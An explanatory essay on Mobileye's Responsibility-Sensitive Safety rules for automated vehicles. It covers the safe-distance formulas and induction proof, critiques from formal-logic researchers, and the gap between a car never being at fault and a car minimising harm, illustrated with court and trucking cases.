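# Driving rules that aim at never being at fault: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the gap between avoiding blame and avoiding harm

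## Fault, harm and preventability on the road

In an automated vehicle, software does all the driving, with no human on call to take over in the moment. Some developers bind that software with formal rules that set mathematical limits on how close the vehicle may come to other road users, and on how it must brake or steer once it is too close. The best known such rules are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced RSS for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Mobileye substantially revised it in 2018. A vehicle that follows the rules may still crash, but RSS comes with a proof that the vehicle will never be responsible for the crash, as the model defines responsibility.

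People want to know who was responsible for a crash, whether anyone could have prevented it, and how much harm it did, meaning death, injury and damage to anyone involved. A careless driver is often both responsible for the crash and the one who could have prevented it, but responsibility, preventability and harm do not have to go together.

### A collision in Scotland

The UK Supreme Court case *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) arose from a collision on a country road in January 2004. A school minibus stopped in fading light with its hazard lights on, and a 13-year-old girl got off. A driver was coming the other way at about 50 mph, where the limit was 60. He could see the stationary bus for at least 200 metres but did not slow down. The girl walked round the back of the bus, paused at its corner, took a step or two into the road and broke into a run. The car hit her at about 50 mph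 and injured her severely.

The girl could have prevented the collision by waiting, and the driver could have prevented it by slowing down earlier. Once she appeared, he could do nothing, because his car was only 30 to 40 metres away. The trial judge held that a reasonable speed was between 30 and 40 mph, and that the driver should have slowed to 40 mph at least 100 metres before the bus. A car covers 100 metres in 4.47 seconds at 50 mph and 5.59 seconds at 40 mph. The judge found that the extra 1.12 seconds would have given the girl time to get clear of the car.

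Fault was much harder to settle. The driver had told the court that the risk of children running out was "not his fault". The trial judge found him negligent but put 90% of the responsibility on the girl and cut her damages by that much. An appeal court reduced her share to 70%, and the Supreme Court, by three judges to two, reduced it to 50%. All three courts worked from the same speeds and distances. Lord Reed, for the majority, wrote that no court can show its split to be correct, because the driver's breach of a duty to someone else and the girl's failure to take enough care of herself cannot be measured on the same scale.

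### What fault means

The driver's half of the blame rests on the law of negligence. People owe a duty of care to anyone their actions could hurt, which means they must act with reasonable care. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, define negligence as behaviour that falls short of the care a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. A driver can obey the traffic code and still be negligent, as the Scottish driver was at 10 mph under the limit. Breaking the code is usually negligent, and in US law a driver who violates a traffic statute without an excuse is negligent automatically, a doctrine called negligence per se.

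Because insurers cannot hold a trial for every minor collision, Ontario's *Fault Determination Rules* (1990) set each driver's percentage of fault by the type of collision. A driver who runs into the back of another car in the same lane is 100% at fault, as is a driver who turns left into the path of an oncoming car. Insurers must ignore the weather, road conditions and visibility, so a driver who was merely unlucky can be assigned as much fault as one who was reckless.

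"Responsible" is an even looser word. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) separates four senses of it: having a task or duty, being a cause of an outcome, being legally liable for it, and deserving moral blame for it. A person can be liable without being at fault, or even without having helped cause the outcome. RSS adds a technical sense in which a driver is responsible for a collision if that driver broke the model's rules beforehand, though a court may judge responsibility differently.

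### What preventable means

Companies that employ drivers often keep a separate record of crashes that the driver could have avoided, whoever was to blame. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates lorries and coaches in the US, considers an accident preventable if a driver with normal judgement and foresight could have foreseen it, and could have avoided it by steps within the driver's control that did not risk another mishap. FMCSA's *Crash Preventability Determination Program* (2020), the notice that set up its current review scheme, states that a preventability finding does not establish fault or liability, and federal law bars its use in a civil suit for damages.

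With both standards in hand, it is possible to find a collision for every combination.

| | Preventable | Not preventable |
|---|---|---|
| **At fault** | A driver follows too closely and runs into the car ahead when it brakes. | A driver keeps a careful distance, slides on ice that nobody could have foreseen, and hits the car ahead. |
| **Not at fault** | A car darts into a lorry's lane to get past roadworks and scrapes the lorry, whose driver could have given way. | A car shoots out of a hidden exit a few yards in front of a lorry. |

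The fault verdicts in the table follow Ontario's rules, wherever the collision took place. The top row is hypothetical. The bottom row comes from American trucking magazines, which print the rulings of a review committee at the US National Safety Council. In Overdrive's *Prepare to yield?*, a Camaro driver saw construction ahead, accelerated out of the centre lane and tried to squeeze past a slow lorry. She was wearing a neck brace and could not turn her head to check the gap. The lorry driver protested that nobody could have anticipated such a move, but the committee ruled that he should have expected her either to stop or to veer into his lane, and should have been ready to yield. In the hidden-exit case, from CCJ, a teenager drove blindly out of a high-fenced apartment complex. The lorry driver braked at once and tried to steer clear, and the committee ruled that he could not have avoided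 hitting her.

A collision's place in the table does not show how much harm it caused. The preventable scrape with the Camaro chipped some paint on the lorry and further damaged an already dented panel on the car. The unpreventable collision mangled the front of a sports car and left its driver shaken. Nobody was badly hurt in either. The Scottish girl was badly hurt in a collision that both parties could have prevented, and the final court blamed them equally.

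The right-hand column is uncertain because "preventable" depends on how much care the assessor demands. The National Safety Council's guidelines, reproduced in the Network of Employers for Traffic Safety's *Preventable vs. Non-Preventable Incidents* (2010), class most collisions at intersections as preventable even when the professional driver broke no traffic rule. In the same document, the drug company Merck said it considered all collisions preventable to some degree, which would leave the column empty. Some verdicts also depend on matters other than driving skill. Under FMCSA's *Crash Preventability Determination Program* (2024), a crash counts as preventable if the law barred the lorry's driver from driving at the time. A claim that a collision was preventable therefore means little unless it specifies what the driver should have done and from what moment.

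The labels also affect what people do after a collision. AstraZeneca, another of the employers, reported that it was removing the distinction from its drivers' risk profiles. The company had found that drivers in non-preventable collisions still needed coaching, but their managers disagreed.

### Forbidden actions and scored actions

An automated vehicle senses its surroundings, plans what to do, and then sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The planner is the part of the software that uses the sensor data to choose the vehicle's path and speed, including whether to change lanes or overtake a particular car. How much care the vehicle takes depends mostly on the planner, although a careful planner does not help if the sensors miss a pedestrian.

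Engineers can shape its choices in two ways. A constraint forbids certain actions outright. An objective gives every action a score, and the planner picks the highest. In the notation of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, $Q(s,a)$ is the long-term quality of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and a planner that works by score alone chooses

$$\pi(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a \in A} Q(s,a),$$

where $A$ is the set of all available actions. A constraint shrinks the set. If $C(s)$ contains only the actions that the rules permit in situation $s$, the planner takes the best-scoring member of $C(s)$, however well some forbidden action might have scored. RSS is a constraint. In its simplest form, each nearby road user implies a ceiling on how hard the vehicle may accelerate, and the vehicle obeys the lowest one.

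Suppose a planner is approaching the Scottish minibus and can choose between 30, 40, 50 and 65 mph. The speed limit is a constraint that rules out 65 but does not rank the other speeds. An objective could rank them, for example by crediting each speed with the time it saves and subtracting the chance that a child runs out, multiplied by how badly the car would hurt her. The planner would slow to 30 if injury were weighted heavily and stay at 50 if it were weighted lightly. Someone has to choose that weight, and a bad choice produces a car that endangers children to save time. A constraint does not allow that trade-off, and an inspector can check whether the car obeyed it, but it does not distinguish between the options it permits. If a planner's only constraint concerns fault, any further effort to avoid harm has to come from the objective, which a proof about the constraint does not cover.

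### Why engineers settle for less than "no collisions"

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why an engineer cannot prove that a vehicle will never crash, which would be the ideal guarantee. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. Consider a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If it brakes, the car behind may hit it. If it holds its speed, a car alongside may swerve into it. Whatever it does, another driver can cause a collision, so none of its actions is absolutely safe. A car that uses motorways with more than two lanes will end up in this position sooner or later, and could avoid it only by staying off such motorways.

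This argument is sound, so any guarantee has to cover something narrower than collisions in general. Fault is one candidate, but there are others.

One approach to safety is a statistical guarantee, such as a cap on fatal crashes per hour of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this as unworkable. They put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours and argue that society will expect machines to do a thousand times better. Showing a rate of one per billion hours would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving at 30 mph. Even driving that far without a fatal crash would be weak evidence, because a vehicle with a probability $p$ of a fatal crash in each hour has a probability of $(1-p)^{1/p}$, or about 37% for small $p$, of going $1/p$ hours without one. They also argue that any change to the planning software would mean starting the count again. The difficulty of gathering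 evidence is real for deaths but smaller for injuries and property damage, which are far more common, so evidence about them arrives sooner, as Koopman and Widen point out.

Another candidate, from robotics, is "passive safety", which requires a robot to be able to stop completely before it touches an obstacle. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) contains a proof of it. Nothing collides if everything that moves obeys this rule, and if something careless hits the robot, the robot is at least standing still, which keeps the impact small. This reasoning is about harm, but it suits a slow robot better than a car, because a stationary car on a motorway can be a serious hazard.

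Fault has a different attraction, which is that human driving already depends on it. Driving would be impossible for anyone who had to allow for the worst that others could do. People instead make reasonable assumptions about others, such as how hard the car in front might brake, and the duty of care requires them to drive carefully given those assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues express one interpretation of that duty mathematically. They want a vehicle that is never part of the cause of an accident and is cautious enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They also want the rules to permit fairly assertive driving, because an overly defensive car confuses the people around it and blocks traffic. They argue that if every road user kept to the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents, so a car that was never at fault would also never crash.

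Real traffic contains people who speed, run red lights and step out from behind buses, so a car that is never at fault can still crash. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of robotaxis that other cars hit from behind so often that it has twice as many rear-end crashes as cars with human drivers. The driver behind takes the blame every time, so the robotaxis could keep a guarantee of never being at fault. How much is lost by aiming to avoid blame rather than to minimize harm depends on how often a blameless vehicle could have prevented the crash, and on how much the extra caution would have burdened everyone else on the road.

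## How RSS defines a driver who is never responsible

Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and one of the three people who wrote the RSS model, presented it at a forum in Seoul on 17 October 2017. Intel, which owned Mobileye, said in its press release for the launch that the formula would ensure that a self-driving car behaves responsibly and does not cause accidents "for which it can be blamed". It also described a "Safe State" in which the car could not be the cause of an accident, whatever other vehicles did. Shashua called on the industry and policymakers to write standards that "definitively assign accident fault".

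Shashua had a commercial reason to care about fault. According to Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech*, he argued in 2018 that liability for a driverless car's accident falls on the technology's suppliers and the carmakers, not the passengers. He told reporters that such cars would remain a science project without a model for deciding who was responsible. With one, a company would only have to show that its car had made no sensing mistake, because the car's actions could then not have caused the accident and the blame would lie with the other driver.

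In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017), Shashua wrote that people who saw this as an attempt to avoid liability had misunderstood it, and that human judgement includes "avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". He also told critics that an accident would count against the model if the party at fault under RSS was not the party at fault by common sense. Mobileye had checked 37 crash scenarios from a US government study, which covered 99.4% of six million crashes, and had found no such case. That exercise did not test whether the blameless car could have prevented the crash.

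Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argued that carmakers had a standard for component failures and software bugs but none for bad decisions by the planner, which can make a car crash even when everything in it works. Such decisions are hard to rule out because an action that looks harmless can start a chain of events that later ends in a crash that is the car's fault. They therefore wanted rules that a car could check against the current positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, with a proof that obeying the rules now would never put the car at fault later.

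RSS began with five maxims that most drivers would accept: do not hit someone from behind; do not cut in recklessly; right of way is given, not taken; be careful where you cannot see far; and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) takes the resulting model as its starting point.

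### Two cars in one lane

The simplest case is a single-lane road on which nobody overtakes or reverses. One car follows another and has to leave enough room to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work out how much room by imagining the worst that the rear car must allow for. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as RSS assumes it might. The rear car takes a moment to react and happens to be speeding up during that moment. It then brakes, but less sharply than the car in front. The safe distance is the smallest gap that lets both cars come to rest without a collision:

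$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{accel}}$ during the response time and must then brake with a deceleration of at least $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes with a deceleration of at most $b_{\max}$. The plus sign after the bracket turns any negative result into zero.

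Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, about 45 mph, and the response time is 0.5 seconds. The rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel during the response time, at its original speed | 20 × 0.5 | 10 m |
| Extra travel because it is speeding up | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
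| Rear car's braking distance, from 21 m/s | 21² ÷ (2 × 4) | 55.125 m |
| Front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts | 20² ÷ (2 × 8) | −25 m |
| **Safe distance** | | **about 40.4 m** |

In this worst case the front car stops after 2.5 seconds. The rear car stops 3.25 seconds later, with the two bumpers almost touching. Most of the 40 metres is needed because the rear car brakes only half as hard as the front car. The safe distance also depends heavily on the front car's speed. Under the formula, it rises to 65.4 metres if the front car is standing still and falls to zero, making any gap safe, if the front car is pulling away at 33 m/s.

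A situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. Two cars cruising at 20 m/s with 35 m between them are in a dangerous situation, even if neither driver feels alarmed. The proper response defines what each driver must do next.

For the first half second after the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car in the example may do anything except accelerate at more than 2 m/s². It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still unsafe, it must stay where it is. The front car, too, must follow a rule, and brake no harder than 8 m/s². The danger often passes quickly, because a slower car needs less room. If the front car holds its 20 m/s, half a second of braking slows the rear car to 18 m/s and cuts the safe distance from 40.4 m to 29.4 m.

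A road user is responsible for a collision if it failed to make the proper response beforehand. In a single lane, the responsible car is usually the rear one, because it braked too late or too gently, but it can be the front one. Suppose the gap is 40.4 m and the front car brakes at 10 m/s². It stops after 20 m instead of the 25 m it would need at its braking limit, and a rear car that did only what the rules required would hit it at about 6 m/s. Under the one-lane rules, the front car is responsible because it exceeded its limit and the rear car did not. Ontario's insurers would instead put 100% of the fault on the rear driver. The full model is slightly stricter with the rear car, because the fifth maxim requires it to brake harder if that would have avoided the collision.

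### Sideways distance and right of way

On a wider road, cars can safely travel side by side, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. The calculation assumes that both cars accelerate sideways towards each other throughout the response time, then slow their sideways movement to a stop. The distance is safe if a small margin remains between them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include the margin because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

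A situation is dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. For example, suppose a car in the left lane is 10 m ahead of a car in the right lane, and both are travelling at 20 m/s. They are too close lengthwise, but this is not dangerous while each keeps to its lane. If the left-hand car starts to move across, the danger begins when the sideways distance becomes unsafe, so the proper response is to stop moving sideways. The right-hand car is already complying. If the left-hand car carries on and the two collide, the left-hand car is responsible, even though the other car hit it from behind.

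RSS measures positions along and across the lane, so its rules work on bends. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, and the one travelling in the wrong direction must brake harder.

At junctions, RSS also gives one route priority. Otherwise, main-road traffic would have to slow down for every car arriving from a side road, because in the main road's coordinates that car is moving sideways at great speed. The distance between two cars is safe as long as the one without priority can still stop before it enters the other route. If it no longer can, it must brake, while the car with priority may drive normally. The distance is also safe if the car behind could stop in time for the one ahead, or if the two could not reach the crossing point at the same moment.

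A green light only gives a car priority. If another car has run a red light and is blocking the junction, a car with a green light still has to stop if it has enough room. Shashua confirms that an automated vehicle that hit the blocking car in this situation would be at fault under RSS.

### The proof

The proof that these rules work uses induction, which shows that a property holds at the start and carries over from each stage to the next. In the single-lane case, the property is that the gap is safe and the cars have not collided.

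The rear car starts stationary and may not set off until the gap is safe. If the gap stays safe, the cars never collide, because they cannot touch without first being too close. If the gap becomes unsafe, at that instant it equals the safe distance, which is enough for the rear car to stop even in the worst case that RSS allows for. The rear car makes the proper response, so it does no worse than in that case, and the front car brakes no harder than in that case. Before they can touch, either the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops. If it stops, it waits until the gap is safe before moving off. Either way, the rear car is again moving with a safe gap, and the same argument applies for the rest of the journey.

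Each step of the argument uses only the current gap and speeds, so an engineer does not need to trace the consequences of a decision through the next ten minutes of traffic.

The proof shows only that a rear car making the proper response will never hit the car in front, provided that the front car never reverses and never brakes harder than the assumed maximum. It does not rule out a third car hitting the rear car. It also assumes that the rear car measures the gap correctly and that its brakes deliver the commanded force.

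If every car in the lane follows the rules, no two can collide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia". They extend it to roads with several lanes by applying the induction to every pair of cars, and then to junctions, pedestrians and road users who cannot see each other.

*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) divides the guarantee into a lemma and an assumption. Mathematicians can prove the lemma, that there is no collision if all vehicles comply with the rules, but not the assumption that all vehicles do comply. Haydon and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because manufacturers can build compliance into their vehicles and the rules require little more of pedestrians than not jumping onto a motorway. The assumption might hold on a road reserved for automated vehicles, but Ichiro Hasuo, a member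 of the same team, had already accepted in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) that human drivers may not comply.

The promise that a compliant car is never responsible follows from the definition of responsibility, without the induction. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, treat it as obvious because being responsible means having broken the rules, so a car that keeps them cannot be responsible. A rulebook that prohibited nothing would support the same promise, because nobody could break it. The promise is substantive only because of a further claim, that every collision has at least one responsible party. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if two road users collide in full view of each other, at least one of them must have broken the rules. They accept that there may be no clear culprit when something blocks the view.

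### One pair at a time

RSS deals with each neighbour separately, so it can set one upper limit on a car's acceleration for each neighbour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a star-shape calculation because it considers the car's relation to each neighbour but not the neighbours' relations to one another.

The method works only if a car's duties never conflict. In the basic rules they do not, because each duty towards a car ahead sets a minimum braking rate, and braking at the highest of these rates satisfies them all. The duty not to brake too hard in front of another car does not conflict with these either. In the worked example, a car may have to brake at 4 m/s² for the car ahead, well below the 8 m/s² that the car behind must allow for.

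Suppose RSS also required a front car to speed up a little when another car approached fast from behind. A car in the middle of a queue might then have to both accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead. To resolve the conflict, the planner would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation and a different kind of proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this example to explain why they define the proper response as they do.

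Under the basic rules, then, a car about to be hit from behind only has to avoid braking too hard. Only the fifth maxim could require it to pull forward, and only if doing so breached no duty to anyone else. The basic rules leave out any further duty in order to make the proof work, not because anyone had found that front drivers are unable to help.

Treating pairs separately also affects third parties. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, observe that an RSS car has to avoid its own collisions with others, but not collisions between two other cars. Yet a driver who keeps braking may force the car behind to brake, and a third car may then run into the second. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas analyse such cases in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In their system, an agent has brought about an accident if it could refrain from doing so and deliberately does not.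 They conclude that RSS in effect allows a car to facilitate accidents between others.

The equivalence strictly holds only when the car's action makes the accident certain. Repeated braking makes a pile-up more likely, but a pile-up still requires someone to be following too closely. Even so, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas have found a real omission, because no rule in the model forbids pointless braking within the permitted limit. Shashua himself said that a good model must prevent a similar case, in which an aggressive merge makes the car behind brake, swerve into another lane and cause a collision there. RSS forbids the merge only if it leaves too small a gap, regardless of what happens in the other lane.

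### What logicians found

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote RSS in equations and ordinary English. Researchers who tried to restate it in formal logic, where a computer could check every step, ran into several difficulties.

Roohi and colleagues worked from the text before its October 2018 revision. None of the automatic verification tools they examined could express the problem. They also found rules that made no practical sense, including one under which a rear car that had stopped in a dangerous situation could never move forward again. In the revised text, the duty to brake ends once the gap is safe.

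Their more serious objection is that the safe-distance formula includes a response time but uses both cars' exact current speeds, as if the rear car could measure them instantly. Roohi and colleagues argue informally that cars with a slight delay in perception could follow the rules and still crash, and they were not sure how to fix this. One repair would be to make the response time long enough to cover perceiving as well as reacting. In the worked example, adding half a second for perception would lengthen the safe distance from 40.4 m to 56.5 m.

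Each RSS rule also covers only the driving scenario it was derived for. Haydon and colleagues cite a test in CARLA, a driving simulator, in which a car supervised by an RSS software library behaved dangerously at a junction. They explain that the library was essentially applying the one-lane rule where it did not fit. Their own method lets a computer derive a rule for a car that turns at a junction while another approaches from the opposite direction.

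That method extends the logic in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022). A rule in this logic specifies what must be true when a manoeuvre starts, what the car then does, what will be true when the manoeuvre ends, and what stays true throughout, namely that there is no collision. The end condition lets a rule guarantee progress as well as safety, for instance that a car in difficulty will reach a stopping place at the side of the road.

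Even with a complete set of rules, it would be hard to prove that a planner built on machine learning always obeys them. Hasuo favours letting an ordinary planner drive the car while a much simpler supervisor checks the safe distance at every moment. When the car is about to violate that distance, the supervisor takes over and makes the proper response. The proof then has to cover only the supervisor, and it still applies to the scenarios that have rules even if other scenarios have none.

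The maxims are ambiguous. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, considered the ones about limited visibility and avoiding accidents too vague to formalise. That is fair of the maxims as worded, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also define both mathematically. Under the maxim that right of way is given, not taken, every car at a junction would wait unless one of them also had a duty to give way. Taken literally, the maxim also requires a car either to stay out of the junction or to have everyone's consent to enter, so a car sliding into the junction on a wet road would have a duty to make everyone else give way.

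It is also unclear whether RSS requires assertive driving or only permits it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a careful driver must wait for a gap so large that changing lanes would affect nobody. In their 2020 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas turned this into an obligation, and commented that RSS sometimes requires an automated vehicle to force its way in. In the 2021 version they made it a permission, which a cautious car may decline to use. The choice matters to anyone who wants an RSS car to drive more carefully than its rules demand, because under the obligation some of that extra care would break a rule.

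The claim about responsibility was the hardest to formalize. Hasuo sets two requirements for every RSS rule. The proper response must avoid a collision whenever it starts from a safe gap, and a car that carries it out must respect the five maxims, so that other road users can rely on it. Hasuo proves the first requirement as a theorem for the one-lane rule. For the second there is only an informal argument, because the maxims are not formally defined. The argument is that a car that avoids collisions satisfies the maxims about hitting people from behind and avoiding accidents, and that the other three do not apply in a single lane.

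Hasuo still regards compliance with the rules as strong evidence that a car acted responsibly, and expects it to help settle who is liable after a crash. A car's log could confirm that it kept 40.4 m back and braked on time, but somebody had to judge whether that was a responsible distance for that road and weather before applying the equations.

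## The duty to avoid other drivers' mistakes

In May 2018, at a conference run by Intel's investment arm, Shashua repeated the promise that an RSS vehicle would never cause an accident. A reporter who attended called this "dangerously myopic" in The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018). The promise seemed to imply that it would be acceptable for automated vehicles to crash more often than human drivers, as long as the owner's definition of "cause" put the blame elsewhere.

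RSS already contained a partial answer to this charge, and Mobileye published a fuller one five months later.

### From blame to the duty of care

In the December 2017 and March 2018 versions of their paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues listed only the first four of the five maxims. They presented RSS as a model of who is to blame for an accident, but warned that it formalised common sense rather than legal blame.

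Even then, a vehicle with a green light had to brake for a car that ran a red one, if it had time to stop. The early versions also required a "minimal evasive effort" when another car cut in too close ahead. The vehicle had to brake at some minimum rate even though it had done nothing wrong. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a white paper from the four-rule period, describes this as moderate braking that keeps dangerous situations from lasting long.

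Shashua explained in November 2017 that an RSS vehicle could break traffic law to escape a collision, for instance by crossing a solid line. The vehicle was allowed to do this but not required to.

The October 2018 version turned the permission into a duty. It presents RSS as an interpretation of the legal duty of care and adds the fifth rule, that a vehicle must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also renamed the "blame time", when a situation becomes dangerous, the "danger threshold time", although the old name still appears in a few places. They now described the rules for "assigning responsibility" for collisions with pedestrians as rules for "avoiding collisions" with them.

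The change went beyond wording. Any duty added to the proper response also adds to the collisions for which a vehicle can be responsible.

### How the fifth rule works

Three definitions, numbered 11 to 13 in the October 2018 paper, turn the fifth rule into something a computer can check.

Definition 11 gives the vehicle a "naive prediction" of what another road user will do, which is to carry on as before. A car at position $p_0$ with speed $v_0$ and acceleration $a_0$ will, after $t$ seconds, be at

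$$p(t) = p_0 + v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2} a_0 t^2.$$

If the car is slowing down, the formula applies until the car stops, after which it stays where it is. The same calculation covers sideways movement. Elsewhere RSS plans for the worst that others may reasonably do, but that would not work here because a driver who is already breaking the rules could, in the worst case, prevent almost any escape.

Definition 12 uses "legal" only to mean that an evasive manoeuvre meets the definition's own conditions. Under the naive prediction, the manoeuvre must avoid the collision and leave the vehicle out of danger afterwards. It must also respect the vehicle's duties to everyone else. In particular, the vehicle may not brake harder than the limit that following drivers must allow for, which is 8 m/s² in the worked example.

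Under Definition 13, if a situation is dangerous and the ordinary proper response will not prevent a collision, the vehicle must carry out a legal evasive manoeuvre if one exists. Otherwise, it need only make the ordinary response.

"Without causing another" therefore also has a technical meaning. If the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² to avoid a car ahead and a tailgater hits it from behind, under RSS the tailgater is responsible for the collision, because the vehicle stayed within its braking limit and the tailgater did not keep a safe distance.

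Mobileye has been less clear about whether an escape must also obey the traffic code. Its *RSS Explained* (2019) applies the duty if the vehicle can avoid the crash "safely and legally". Mobileye's web page on RSS, however, requires the vehicle to veer into the next lane to avoid a sudden obstacle even if this breaks the rules about lane lines or hard shoulders, as long as it causes no other collision. Only the web page's wording would require a vehicle to cross a solid line to avoid a crash. That wording is closer to what Shashua described in 2017.

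The standard example of a compulsory swerve involves three cars in one lane. An automated vehicle follows another car at a safe distance. The car in front swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary third car that is too close for the automated vehicle to stop in time. If the next lane is free, the automated vehicle must swerve too. If that lane is occupied, it may hit the stationary car. Nobody would then be clearly responsible, because the driver who swerved responded improperly to the stationary car but was not part of the collision.

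### Hard braking and red lights

The two cars from the earlier example show how much the fifth rule can add. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², beyond its limit of 8 m/s², it stops after 20 m, which leaves the rear car 60.4 m in all. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 m during its half-second response time and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then has about 50.1 m left to stop.

| Rear car's braking | Distance needed to stop | Result |
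|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s², the minimum | 55.1 m | Hits the front car at 6.3 m/s (14 mph) |
| 4.5 m/s² | 49.0 m | Stops with 1.1 m to spare |
| 8 m/s², the maximum | 27.6 m | Stops with 22.6 m to spare |

A rear car that braked only at the required minimum rate would not be at fault under the one-lane rules, but it shares the responsibility under the fifth rule because it could legally have avoided the collision by braking harder.

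Slightly firmer braking is enough here, and the rear car could brake much harder. If the front car had hit a wall and stopped dead, a rear car braking at 8 m/s² would still have stopped about 2.6 m short of it. This margin exists because the safe distance assumes that the rear car brakes weakly, while the fifth rule relies on the braking it actually has. On a wet road, the car may have much less braking available.

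The fifth rule also covers a case at junctions that the ordinary rules leave out. Suppose a car runs a red light and stalls in the path of an automated vehicle travelling at 20 m/s. On the same worst-case assumptions, the vehicle needs 65.4 m to stop at the minimum braking rate. The ordinary rules require it to stop if the other car blocks the road further away than that, but allow a vehicle with priority to "drive normally" if the distance is shorter. Braking at 8 m/s² stops the vehicle within 37.8 m, so the fifth rule requires it to brake for a car that blocks its path between about 38 and 65 m away. At less than 38 m, the rule requires it to act only if it can swerve clear.

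### Where the duty stops

The duty begins only once the situation is dangerous. The American review committee expected the lorry driver at the roadworks to be ready for the Camaro before it veered across. Under RSS, a vehicle in his position would have had no duty to evade the Camaro until it came too close sideways.

This limit matters most when a vehicle is going too fast for any escape to work. An automated vehicle in the Scottish driver's place, with a half-second response time and brakes that deliver 8 m/s², would need about 42 m to stop from 50 mph. The girl appeared 30 to 40 m ahead, so braking could not have prevented the collision, and without room to swerve the fifth rule would have required nothing more. From 40 mph the same vehicle would need about 29 m and would have stopped in time, but the fifth rule does not require it to slow down beforehand. Any duty to do so has to come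 from the fourth rule, on limited visibility, and depends on what that rule allows the vehicle to assume about people it cannot see.

The naive prediction can also be wrong. A driver who has drifted into the wrong lane may notice and steer back, into the path of an oncoming vehicle that has moved aside to avoid a collision. If a driver brakes gently at first and then hard, the prediction will understate the danger to the car behind until late in the braking. More complex predictions might handle such cases better, but they would make it harder to check whether the vehicle had followed the rule.

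Finally, the manoeuvre must avoid the collision altogether. Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with cars on both sides. A car going at 10 m/s swerves in front of it, and the situation becomes dangerous when the two are 10 m apart. After the automated vehicle's response time, the gap is 5 m. The automated vehicle would have to brake at 10 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is above its limit, and it has no room to swerve, so no legal manoeuvre can prevent the collision.

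The vehicle then has to make only the ordinary proper response. Since the sideways distance was the last to become unsafe, that response is to avoid moving sideways towards the other car. The vehicle is already doing this, so it can keep going at 20 m/s and hit the other car with a speed difference of 10 m/s without being responsible. Braking at 8 m/s² would have reduced the difference to about 4.5 m/s and the energy of the impact by about 80%.

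The earlier versions required the vehicle to brake after an unsafe cut-in even if braking would not prevent the collision. If regulators had set the minimum braking rate at 4 m/s², the speed difference on impact would have been about 7.7 m/s. Mobileye had a similar rule for pedestrians who emerge from behind an obstacle. To escape responsibility, a vehicle had to brake until it stopped or hit the pedestrian, and its average speed after the pedestrian came into view had to be lower than the pedestrian's. This was partly because an impact at very low speed should not do severe damage. The October 2018 version has no such rule. It requires more of a vehicle that can avoid a collision, but it relaxed the requirements for cases where the vehicle can only make the collision less severe.

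In practice, a well-designed planner would brake in both cases, because its objective would penalise a violent crash, but the proof does not depend on such a design. Jack Weast, who has presented RSS for Mobileye, met the same limit in slides published by NIST, the US standards institute. He recommends an evasive manoeuvre if there is room around an object in the road. If there is no room, he writes that "we may have no choice" and leaves open how the vehicle should respond.

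### Mobileye's reasons for the limits

Shashua argued that a vehicle should not cause one accident to avoid a worse one, because judgements of severity are subjective and may miss something important, such as a baby in the back seat of the car it hits instead. Mobileye chose not to allow such swaps, but he said it could add them if society wanted, through "blame transitivity", under which whoever started the chain of events would be responsible for all the collisions in it.

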